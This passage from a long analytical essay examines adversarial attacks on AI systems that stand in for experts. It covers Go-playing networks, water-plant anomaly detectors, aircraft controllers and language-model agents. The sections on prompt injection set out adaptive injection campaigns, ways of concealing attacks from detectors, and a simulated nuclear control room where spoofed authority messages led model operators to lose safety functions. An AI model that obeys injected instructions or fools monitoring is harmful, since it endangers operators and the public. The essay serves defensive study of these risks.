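| The same, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| | 27% | 65,536 |
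| The same, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The defences made attacks harder but not impossible. Another new attacker, with less than 5% as much training as the nine-round defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defences also left room for flaws that nobody had been looking for. One attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, a trick that didn't involve rings.

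The new ring attacks differed in the size of the ring, its place on the board and what was inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, and a novice can learn from an explanation how to defend against the whole class. The networks seem to have learned each variety more or less separately. This takes a lot of computing for a defender who has to find every variety first. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

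In 2025 Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games that the original attackers had supplied. KataGo could already resist a fixed set of old attacks in 2023, and such resistance is little evidence of how the new network would perform against an attacker who trains against it.

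KataGo itself moved to a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but these are gains in ordinary play. An attacker used rings to beat a pure transformer in 2024, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone. Finding out would require training a new attacker.

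### What a detector at a water plant counts as normal

In a plant, a model may take over the job of watching for trouble. Much of the research on such models uses SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security experiments. The university has published days of readings from the plant's sensors, pumps and valves, some recorded during normal operation and some while researchers attacked the plant.

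A learned anomaly detector trains on the normal readings. It learns to predict what each instrument should show next, given what all of them have shown recently, and then compares the prediction with the actual reading. If *s* is the state that the instruments report and *ŝ* is the state that the model expected, the detector stays silent as long as

*d*(*s*, *ŝ*) < τ

where *d* measures the distance between the two and τ is a threshold. The engineers can't set τ at zero, because pumps vibrate and gauges are imprecise. If they set it low, the detector raises alarms all day. The higher they set it, the more room they leave for false readings.

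Suppose a tank has a floor area of 1.5 m² and takes in 2 m³ of water an hour, measured by a flow meter accurate to 1%. A detector that compares the tank's level with the flow must tolerate a discrepancy of 0.02 m³ an hour, or about 13 mm of depth. An attacker who stayed within that tolerance every hour could move the reported level 32 cm away from the real one in a day. A detector that adds up small discrepancies over time would catch this, so to evade it the attacker would have to shift the level more slowly or falsify the flow readings too. An operator who looked into the tank would also notice the difference.

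Falsifying several instruments consistently is difficult, because the model has learned how their readings vary together. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) first tried to hide an attack by replaying old, normal readings. Unless they could replace nearly all of the readings, this caused more alarms, because the replayed values were inconsistent with the genuine ones. Calculating which false values would look normal worked much better. On data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed related to SWaT, changing 4 of 82 readings reduced the share of attack periods that the detector caught from 68% to 12%. The attacker in that test could see the detector's response and adjust, but the researchers also built a version of the attack that learned only from examples of normal data.

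Many plants back up an anomaly detector with fixed rules, such as a rule that a valve can't be shut while water is flowing through it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) required their false values to pass such rules as well as fool the detector. On SWaT and WADI, the attack still reduced the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average. The attacker knew the detectors' internal workings. The tests involved only programs, so they don't show whether a plant operator would have believed the false values.

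### A learning attacker on real equipment

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, January 2026) tested an attacker that learns, like the Go attackers, on industrial hardware. A commercial Siemens controller ran a rig that mixes liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank, and five types of neural network monitored the rig for intrusions. The AI replaced the person who watches for attacks, while conventional automation ran the plant.

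The attacker consists of two programs that learn by reinforcement. One chooses when to act, and the other chooses which messages between the controller and the plant's equipment to delay. They only delay genuine messages and don't forge readings. The delays stay within limits that the equipment tolerates, so valves open and close slightly late. The programs are rewarded both for disturbing the process and for avoiding detection. They were trained in a simulation before the researchers tested them on the real rig, against detectors that used different data from the detectors in training.

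The researchers always assumed that the attacker had already reached the plant's innermost network, and varied only what the attacker knew about the detectors. For comparison, they also tested an attacker that delayed messages at random. The table gives the ranges across the five detectors, with the learned attacker in its more cautious mode.

| Attacker | Attacks that the detectors caught | Alarms that were genuine |
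|---|---|---|
| Random delays | 84–99% | 82–99.7% |
| Learned, knows nothing about the detector | 69–70% | 51% |
| Learned, knows part of its design | 28–37% | 54–56% |
| Learned, knows everything | 0.1% or less | 52–75% |

Pasikhani and colleagues report 69.24% as the largest fall in detection for an attacker with partial knowledge. That figure comes from the attacker's bolder mode and seems to be based on a misprint, because the detection rate listed for it is inconsistent with the other two scores in the same row. The largest fall in the cautious mode was about 68%, so the error makes little difference.

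The detector in the second row caught 70% of attacks, but only 51% of its alarms were genuine, so it raised about 67 false alarms for every 70 real ones. If the test contained equal numbers of attack and normal periods, the detector flagged about two thirds of the normal periods too, and raising alarms at random would have worked nearly as well.

The damage was modest. In the trial runs that the researchers used to tune the attacker, the setting they chose made the valves and pumps work 7.9% more often and lowered output by 4.1%. Over months, that would wear out equipment and spoil some batches. The researchers expect the method to suit slow processes such as blending and dosing. The delays would be conspicuous in machines that must react within milliseconds, such as safety systems. The researchers also left out detectors that rely on fixed physical rules or on independent measurements such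 as power use, which might have noticed the extra valve movements.

The main results don't include an operator's judgement either, and it's hard to guess what difference an operator would make. A technician beside the tank might hear that a valve had become more active, but an 8% increase seems hard for anyone to notice. An operator at a screen would see only genuine values.

### Alarms that nobody believes

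An attacker may find it easier to trigger false alarms until staff ignore the detector, and then attack, than to hide from it. The failed replays in Erba and colleagues' tests show that this takes little skill, since clumsy false readings raised more alarms than the attack would have raised by itself.

Suppose a plant normally gets one false alarm a week and somebody spends half an hour investigating each one. An attacker who causes 20 a day creates ten hours of work a day. The staff could raise the threshold τ, which would let larger false readings pass without an alarm, or they could stop investigating every alarm. Either choice helps the attacker, and either would seem sensible to people who had investigated a hundred alarms in a row and found nothing wrong. The laboratory tests showed that an attacker can cause the alarms, but they did not measure how staff respond.

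This attack works only if a person decides how to respond to the detector's alarms. If the detector shut the plant down automatically, nobody would grow tired of false alarms, but each one would cause a shutdown, so the attacker could stop production at will.

### Choosing the moment

An attacker can also target the model that controls a machine, such as one that opens and closes a valve. Pasikhani and colleagues review earlier work on controllers trained by reinforcement learning and describe attacks that alter what the controller observes only at selected moments. In one, the attacker waits until the controller strongly prefers one action to the others, when a wrong choice probably does the most harm. In another, the attacker predicts how the controller will respond over many steps and guides it towards a dangerous state that it would never reach in a single step.

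For a learned valve controller like the one at Yokkaichi, a few false readings during a sudden drop in temperature might do more harm than a week of them in mild weather. Much of the related research on physical systems was done in simulators. Pasikhani and colleagues note this about studies of power grids, drones and similar systems, and warn that simulations may not capture the complexity of real operations.

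### Aircraft that steer by camera or by numbers

A camera gives an aircraft's control system many inputs, so tiny changes to them can add up. But the camera also takes a new picture many times a second, so an error on one picture may do no harm if the system corrects it on the next. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for sequences of small image disturbances that would make a camera-guided aircraft fail while taxiing. They found such sequences in simulation and were able to trace the failures to a cause that engineers could understand and address.

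In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of AI-controlled robots and vehicles, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general problem, in which small errors grow as they pass from perception to decision to movement and back again. Engineers use feedback because it can also shrink errors, but the taxiing experiment shows that an adversary may be able to find sequences for which feedback fails to shrink them.

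The search in that experiment used knowledge of the network and could alter the images directly. It was designed to find failures, and nobody claimed that a saboteur could cause them from outside the aircraft. To mislead a landing system by marking a runway, an attacker would need marks that kept working as the runway grew in the camera's view and the light and angle changed. The experiment did not include a pilot, who would also have instruments and a view of the whole airfield.

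*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 small networks made for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes only five values, describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and gives one of five instructions, such as a gentle turn to the left. With so few inputs, the researchers could use mathematical proof instead of sampling. For some of the encounters they examined, they proved that no change to these values up to a given size could alter the instruction, while for others they found a small change that did.

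Such a proof holds even against an attacker with complete knowledge of the network, which no number of failed attacks could establish. But it covers only the range of values and the properties that somebody thought to specify, and it assumes that the five numbers are true. False position signals, which are a real problem in aviation, would break that assumption. An attacker might also succeed without them, by flying a hostile drone on a path that creates an awkward encounter. Every number that the network received would then be correct, just as every move the Go attacker plays is legal.

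### Are the attackers realistic?

Engineers often object that these experiments assume the attacker has already done the hard part. Someone who can already delay messages inside a plant's control network, or rewrite images sent from an aircraft's camera, could probably open a valve or disable the camera. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to another attack on KataGo, in which researchers added two badly chosen moves to the board. They point out that an attacker who can force an opponent's moves could simply make the opponent resign.

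The objection is right about many studies, including some of those above. A plant with a limited budget should replace stolen passwords and close exposed remote connections before it addresses a neural network's response to tiny changes in its input. *Baiting AI* also supplies some evidence that secrecy helps. The learned attacker went almost unnoticed when it had full information about the detector, but detectors raised alarms during 70% of its attacks when it had none.

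One reason an intruder who can already open a valve may need more than that access is to avoid being noticed. If the intruder opened it openly, an interlock might block the command, or an operator might see it and cut the connection. Slow damage that sets off no alarm can continue for months, but to cause it the intruder has to deceive whatever is monitoring the plant.

The Go attack provides a stronger answer, because the attacker played legal moves and had no special power over the victim. It needed only a copy of KataGo to practise on, which anyone can download. Once people understood the weakness, they used it against programs whose code they had never seen. An attacker who can buy the same industrial controller or document checker as the target is in a similar position, and so is a former employee of the company that made it. The learning attacker in *Baiting AI* also needed a simulation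 of the plant, which is harder to get, though stolen plant data would help to build one.

Even so, Go is an easier setting for an attacker than a real plant. The rules never change, the attacker can practice on an exact copy, and losing a game has no consequences. A real plant's behavior changes as its equipment ages, so a simulation of it is always somewhat wrong, and a failed attempt may prompt engineers to investigate. The laboratory tests don't show how many attempts a real attacker could make before that happened.

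## Laboratory attacks on language models that act as operators

A large language model reads and writes ordinary text, so it can do work that a valve controller can't, such as discussing an alarm with a colleague or assessing an application for benefits. This also makes an attack easier to start, because someone who wants to mislead the model can begin by writing it a sentence. To fool the Go programs and the water-plant detectors, researchers had to train an attacking program or calculate false readings.

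### One stream of text

A language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given everything before it:

P(next token | instructions, documents, output so far)

The items after the bar form a single sequence. Suppose a benefits agency instructs a model to check whether a claimant's letter reports a change of income. If the letter contains an instruction to approve the claim, it enters the calculation in the same way as the agency's instructions. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give priority to the agency's instructions, which usually works. But this priority is a learned tendency, not a rule that the software enforces, so an attacker can search for wording that defeats it.

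In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C warned that security professionals who treat the two attacks as the same problem will choose the wrong defences. SQL injection is an older attack on databases, which receive commands from websites in a language called SQL. If a carelessly written website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL that the database will run. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it adds the text, so the text cannot change the command.

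A language model has no equivalent of that gap. David C wrote that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

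A model may treat a sentence in a claimant's letter as an instruction to approve the claim. A human caseworker would probably find the sentence suspicious, because she normally knows who wrote each document and that a claimant has no authority to give her orders. But people also receive orders and information in the same language, and she might obey a well-forged memo from her manager.

Many public employees already give such documents to models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers in American states and territories. In it, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Employees commonly use it to summarise documents and answer emails, many of which will have come from outsiders.

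### Attackers who revise their text

Current models resist most injections that an attacker copies from elsewhere. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a working AI browser had encountered on real websites and tried them on seven models that were carrying out tasks for a user. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model.

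The researchers then let an attacking system revise each failed injection based on what the target had done and try again, up to 64 times. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models. As with KataGo, resistance to a fixed set of attacks was a poor predictor of resistance to an attacker that could adapt.

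Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker needed only a false answer than when the model had to change something, such as a file. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's answer in 40.57% of the first kind of task and made the attacker's change in 7.90% of the second. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 81.43% and 28.52%. A model kept in an advisory role is therefore still exposed to the easier kind of attack, and a false answer is all the attacker needs if a person then acts on it.

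Models also followed injections that they could recognise. In 74.15% of the cases in which one of fifteen models followed an injection, the same model identified the attack when Chen and colleagues asked it only to look for attacks. Asking a model to check for attacks before it starts work might therefore help, but even GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall detection score among general-purpose models, raised a false alarm on about one in seven harmless pages.

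In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave the attacker more resources by setting 16 AI agents to work on each target. The agents shared notes and copied each other's best attempts, with up to 320 tries in total. In each of 100 scenarios, the target had tools for two unrelated kinds of work, and the attackers tried to make it use a tool irrelevant to the user's request. The attacks succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model. They succeeded in 99 against each of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download.

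A model's resistance also depended on which model attacked it. None of three weaker Gemini models beat Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries, but a copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios. A security test can therefore become outdated when somebody releases a better attacking model, even if the tested product has not changed.

The conditions in the main test favoured the attacker, however. The researchers chose harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse, and switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in 320 tries. Under these conditions, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios. It succeeded in 6 of 80 in a smaller test with malicious goals, the outside defences switched on and only 25 tries. The smaller test also used a different attacking model, so the difference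 between the two results doesn't measure how well the outside defences work.

People can also find injections by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

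Most attacks in the competition had to succeed without the user noticing. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user. Someone supervising the agent through its summaries would have had no reason to look further. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they needed, advantages that a real attacker might lack. Newer models also resist the contestants' methods better. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from the competition work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

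Defences that rely on the model's own judgement seem to weaken under prolonged attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every such defence eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

The measured success rate of an attack can depend on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when a set of rules did. For a model that runs a plant, researchers can use a clearer test by checking whether the plant ends up in an unsafe state.

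### A simulated nuclear control room

In June 2026, Lee, Choi and colleagues at the South Korean company AIM Intelligence and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute tested language models as operators of a simulated nuclear power plant (*NRT-Bench*). Five AI agents acted as the senior reactor operator, the reactor operator, the turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. In each run, one model filled all five roles.

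The simulator tracks 14 measurements, such as coolant pressure and temperature, along with alarms and 11 subsystems. It uses these to determine whether each of six critical safety functions is intact, degraded or lost. These functions include controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core. An attack succeeds only if the plant loses one of these functions, and the run then stops.

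Fixed rules limited what the agents could do. The simulator classified each action by its type, the equipment involved and the state of the plant, so an attacker gained nothing by persuading an agent to describe a major action as routine. The simulator refused some actions outright, such as bypassing a safety system. Other important actions needed human approval, but a simple program stood in for the human.

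The attackers could not touch the controls and could only send messages, through four channels:

- notices, enquiries and work requests from outside the plant
- messages from someone posing as management or maintenance staff
- advisories and draft procedures from a supplier
- output from a compromised AI agent that the operators might consult

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the attack messages, which belonged to four families: authority spoofing, urgency, gradual escalation and attempts to extract hidden information. An attack could last up to ten turns. After each message, the attacker received a short summary of what had happened, which it could use to write the next one. Almost all the successful attacks took no more than three turns.

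### Two experiments with different results

In the larger experiment, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 under eight combinations of conditions. The plant started either in normal operation or in an accident with a small coolant leak. The safety adviser was either present or absent. Ten optional guardrails were either all on or all off, including a check on the sender's identity, a requirement for two agents to agree on major actions and a limit on the number of messages from each sender.

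The attackers made the plant lose a safety function in 23.7% of the 574 valid sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% of the 574 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Authority spoofing succeeded most often, at 37.8% and 54.2% respectively. Attempts to extract hidden information succeeded least often, at 9.0% and 10.6%.

The other experiment replayed 149 recorded attacks against the same two models and two more, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions, the lowest rate of the four, although it had done worse than GPT-5.4 mini in the larger experiment. The rate was 11.4% for both GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5, and 12.1% for Gemma 4.

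The experiments measured different things, which helps explain this reversal. In the larger one, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and responded to what that model did. In the replay, every model received the same messages in the same order, so the attacker's fourth message might respond to something the model had never done. The researchers had also removed short, incomplete and ambiguous sessions from the recordings, and the remaining 149 covered only seven of the eight combinations. They warn that the recordings may be biased towards the weaknesses of the model that some of them were first made against.

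The replay can't rank the four models either. The best lost a safety function in 13 sessions and the worst in 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues lead with the replay figures of 8.7% to 12.1% and call the attacks adaptive, but a replayed attack can't adapt to the model it is used on. The larger experiment is closer to what a real attacker would do, and its rates were two to four times as high for the two models tested in both.

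### When the same safeguards protect one model and not another

The two models differed most under what should have been the safest conditions, with the plant running normally, all the guardrails on and the adviser present. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 1 of 72 sessions (1.4%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31 of 72 (43.1%).

| Plant at the start | Guardrails | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
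|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Present | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal | Off | Absent | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal | On | Present | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Normal | On | Absent | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Off | Present | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Off | Absent | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Coolant leak | On | Present | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | On | Absent | 29.2% | 44.4% |

The guardrails may have done less for Claude Haiku 4.5 because, according to the logs, it approved many requests from impostors when it played the safety adviser, while GPT-5.4 mini rejected them in the same role. The researchers also suspect that Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited less because it more often wrote in free prose, and the guardrails respond to formal requests and citations of procedures. The adviser also ran on the same model as the operators, so it was hardly an independent check.

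The 1.4% is an outlier even for GPT-5.4 mini. In the other three combinations with guardrails, the attackers succeeded in 57 of about 216 sessions (26.4%), compared with 27.1% without guardrails. Nearly all the average benefit of the guardrails to GPT-5.4 mini therefore comes from one row of the table. Lee and colleagues advise caution about that row because they ran each model with a single random seed.

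They also say that the guardrails can make a model less safe, but the evidence is weak. With guardrails, the average for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results do show that a plant can't assume that guardrails tested with one model will work with another. If a supplier updates the model behind its product, the safeguards might work better or worse even though they haven't changed.

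### What the simulation leaves out

No human crew faced the messages used in *NRT-Bench*, so it doesn't show that models are easier to deceive than the people they would replace. Impersonating a manager and demanding urgent action are ordinary ways to trick people, so a crew's failure rate would probably not be zero. The program that stood in for human approval couldn't telephone the supposed manager to check a request, as a human expert could, but an attacker also couldn't flatter it or wear it down.

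Lee and colleagues call their four models "frontier", but all are small or mid-sized, and larger ones might do better. The simulator is a simplified text model of a plant and doesn't reproduce reactor physics. The simulated loss of a safety function shows that messages alone can lead a team of agents into a bad decision, but not how likely an accident would be at a real reactor, where automatic protection systems can shut down the reaction without the operators.

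### Do different models fail on the same attacks?

Of the 149 replayed attacks, 50 defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap. If so, a plant could reduce its risk by having several models check each action.

The numbers are roughly what chance would produce, however. If the four models failed independently at the rates in the replay, the share of attacks that defeated at least one would be

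1 − (0.886 × 0.913 × 0.879 × 0.886) ≈ 37%

or about 55 attacks. The expected number that defeated all four would be 0.02. Fifty and zero are close to both figures. They do count against a strong shared weakness, because up to 13 attacks could have defeated all four models if the models had tended to fail together. But they don't show that each model has its own distinct weaknesses.

The same model may also respond differently when it receives the same message again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Two tests of one model might therefore have seemed to show different weaknesses. To distinguish real differences between models from chance, researchers would need to repeat each attack on each model several times.

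Lee and colleagues point out that a panel of all four models, allowing an action only when they all agreed, would have stopped every attack in the replay. They describe this as an upper limit on the benefit, because nobody had designed the attacks to beat a panel. Such a panel would also block some legitimate actions, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

The models' failures overlapped much more when attackers could adapt. Chen and colleagues' attacking system beat all seven models on 284 tasks, or 27.73%, compared with about 127 expected if the models had failed independently. Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, failed on about 314 tasks, and in about nine out of ten of those cases all six other models failed too. The system wrote separate text for each model, so these results show that the same tasks were vulnerable, but not that the same text would have worked on every model.

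In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried the same text on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can get past the strongest of several models therefore has a good chance against the rest. Using several models should help most against an attacker who sends the same untested message to all of them.

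### Hidden instructions in documents

A job applicant usually gets one chance to submit a document and doesn't see how a model scored it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screning* (2026) assumes an applicant who knows that employers commonly use AI but can't test anything on the employer's system. This rules out revising an attack hundreds of times, but thousands of applicants can still make one attempt each.

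In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review and score 898 research papers. They then repeated this with an instruction to be positive, hidden so that a person would see only ordinary text in its place. Of the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash raised between 62.6% and 69.4% to 8 or more with the instruction, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 raised only 0.3% to 4.9%.

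Part of that difference arises because GPT-5.4 marks more strictly. It initially gave nearly every paper less than 8, so its set included many papers that Gemini 3 Flash already rated highly, and a small increase was less likely to reach the threshold. But GPT-5.4 also raised only 7.3% to 13.0% of scores by any amount, compared with about 74% for Gemini 3 Flash, so it does seem to have been more resistant. The experiment used one method of hiding the text and no defences. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the effect varied considerably with the wording and position of the instruction.

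A prompt injection can work without giving the model an order. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested résumés with added self-promotional text but no added qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the applicants were similar and few of them used it. It worked less well when applicants varied in quality, although weaker candidates sometimes still overtook stronger ones. The benefit also shrank as more applicants used it. The attack would be harder to contain in a benefits system that pays every claim above a certain score, because one claimant's success wouldn't reduce another's chances.

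Some job applicants already hide instructions in their résumés. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés in which around 1% contained hidden injections, a share that had risen over the previous one to two years. This figure does not measure how often those applicants got the job.

Unlike a language model, a recruiter or caseworker who reads a document on paper can't obey an instruction that isn't visible. This advantage disappears if they read a model's summary instead, and their organisation may not know which they are doing. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) describes reports that scientific reviewers widely use language models to summarise and score papers, even where conferences forbid it. A conference that believes it has kept human reviewers may therefore be open to the same hidden instructions as one that has openly replaced them with models.

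## Experiments on people: what experts notice, and what they lose when a machine does the work

The laboratory attacks on models did not include the people the models would replace. Researchers have tested experts in other experiments, but mostly pilots and doctors rather than plant operators or caseworkers.

A study of whether a machine should take over an expert's job would ideally test the expert alone, the expert supervising the machine, and the machine alone, all on the same cases. Hardly any study does all of this. Two of the studies below simulated an attack. The others measured how people respond to a machine's ordinary mistakes or to mistakes planted by the experimenters, and how people perform after the machine is taken away.

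### Thirty pilots with false instruments

In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues invited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights of about half an hour, each with a simulated radio attack on a different safety system. None of these systems uses AI, but each gives pilots a warning, an order or a path to follow, so the pilots were in effect supervising a machine that an attacker had fed false signals.

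On one flight, the attack set off the ground proximity warning about 500 feet above the ground, as the pilots came in to land. This alarm means that pilots must pull up to avoid hitting terrain. Twenty pilots broke off the landing and climbed away (a go-around). The other ten landed, seven of them because they had recognised the alarm as false. By the second approach, 11 of the 20 who went around had switched the system off, and eight landed while it sounded.

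Another attack made false aircraft appear on the collision avoidance system, which can order a pilot to climb or descend within seconds. Pilots must obey these orders, and all but one did. On average they followed between four and five false orders before turning the system down to report traffic without giving orders. By the end of the flight, 26 of the 30 had turned it down, including 11 who had switched it off entirely. Two pilots returned to the airport they had left.

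Many of these pilots disabled safety equipment after repeated false alarms. They had good reason, because it was giving false information and distracting them from flying. None of the 12 who switched off the terrain warning would have trusted it later in the flight. Most of them were sure of their position and were over fairly flat ground. In mountains, an attacker who got a crew to switch off that warning would have removed a protection they needed.

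The last attack set off no alarm. On a normal landing, a radio beam called the glideslope guides the aircraft down to the start of the runway. The researchers moved it about two kilometres further along, so an aircraft following it would be 107 metres too high. All 30 pilots noticed, but many noticed late. Four corrected their course by eye and landed. The other 26 abandoned the landing and went around at an average height of 930 feet, just over a minute before they would have touched down. On later approaches, most of them stopped using the beam and relied on satellite navigation, ground radar, another part of the landing system or their own view of the runway.

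Every flight stayed safe, but the pilots' caution would cost an airline money. Smith and colleagues estimate that, at 2019 prices, a Boeing 737 uses about $77 of extra fuel in a missed approach and $139 of fuel in a second approach. A diversion to another airport costs between £10,000 and £80,000, according to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. These sums are small compared with the cost of a crash, but an attacker who only wants disruption can rely on the pilots' caution to cause it. Caution can also add risk, because a sudden climb can take an aircraft towards other traffic. Of the pilots, 28 thought that the collision warnings had made their flight less safe.

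Some conditions favoured the pilots. They knew that the study concerned cyber attacks, though not which systems would fail or when, and several said that good weather had helped them. The researchers had also chosen attacks meant to disrupt a flight rather than crash it. But each pilot flew without a co-pilot and with unfamiliar controls. Smith and colleagues also review earlier simulator work in which pilots failed to notice some attacks on navigation, and studies in which pilots struggled with a well-rehearsed stall recovery because they didn't expect the stall.

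### Three radiologists with false scans

Radiologists did far worse. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) built software that adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan, or removes them, and fills in the surrounding tissue to match. They gave 80 scans to three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience, without telling them that 60 were altered. They also gave the scans to an AI model that had won a million-dollar competition in diagnosing lung cancer.

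| Scans | Wrong diagnoses by the three radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

These are the counts per scan. The paper also gives average success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. The first matches the counts, but the counts for removal give about 89%. The paper describes the model as completely fooled, but the model still found cancer in four of the scans from which the software was supposed to have removed it, as many as the best radiologist did. So it made almost no difference in this attack whether a person or a machine read the scan.

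Having several experts didn't help much either. The radiologists caught nine removals between them, so at least 21 of the 30 scans with removed cancer must have fooled all three, as did at least 29 of the 30 scans with added cancer. A good enough forgery seems to remove the advantage of having different people examine a scan, even though the radiologists shared no software.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. Adding cancer now succeeded 70% of the time and removing it 90%. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) gives 60% and 87% for the same experiment. On either set of figures, the warning helped the radiologists with added tumours but did little to help them with removed ones. Even when looking for tampering, they were right about 61% of the time on added cancers and 39% on removed ones,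 when chance would give 50%. They also called some genuine scans fake. A radiologist who knows she may well be wrong might prefer not to report a suspicion.

The radiologists could detect some forgeries. In a further test, the researchers pasted tumours into scans without matching them to the surrounding tissue. The radiologist with five years of experience identified all ten from signs such as severed airways and mismatched image noise, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Three people are a very small sample, but with success rates this high, a larger one would be unlikely to reverse the result.

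### Why the pilots coped

The pilots had evidence that the attacker hadn't touched. A pilot following the false glideslope could compare the aircraft's height with the approach chart, check the lights beside the runway that show when an aircraft is too high, or use a different landing system. The radiologists had only the scan, so an attacker who could alter it controlled all the evidence they saw.

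The pilots could also go around and try again with other equipment, whereas the radiologists in the experiment couldn't order another scan. In a hospital they could have done so, but if the attacker had compromised the network between the scanner and the radiologist, the second scan could be false too. Mirsky and colleagues showed, with a hospital's permission, that a hidden device could intercept scans at that point in the network.

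Base rates also helped the pilots. Some said they normally receive at most one collision-avoidance order a year, so several in half an hour looked wrong whatever the instrument displayed. Radiologists, by contrast, expect to find tumours, and a scan without one surprises them even less.

The pilots probably did better partly because they knew the study was about cyber attacks, but that can't be the main reason, since the radiologists still failed after their warning. The pilots thought the glideslope attack would be much harder to recognise in poor visibility, so the same 30 experts would probably do worse in fog. If the beam had led to a point before the runway instead of beyond its start, the approach might have looked normal until it was nearly too late.

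This makes it easier to predict what a person can contribute. An operator who can look into the tank is in the same position as the pilots, while one in a remote control room is closer to the radiologists. For medical scans, Mirsky and colleagues consider the best protection to be a digital signature that the scanner attaches to each scan, which exposes any later change. The signature would catch forgeries that both the radiologists and the model missed, without any knowledge of cancer, unless the attacker had compromised the scanner itself.

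### When the machine gives wrong advice

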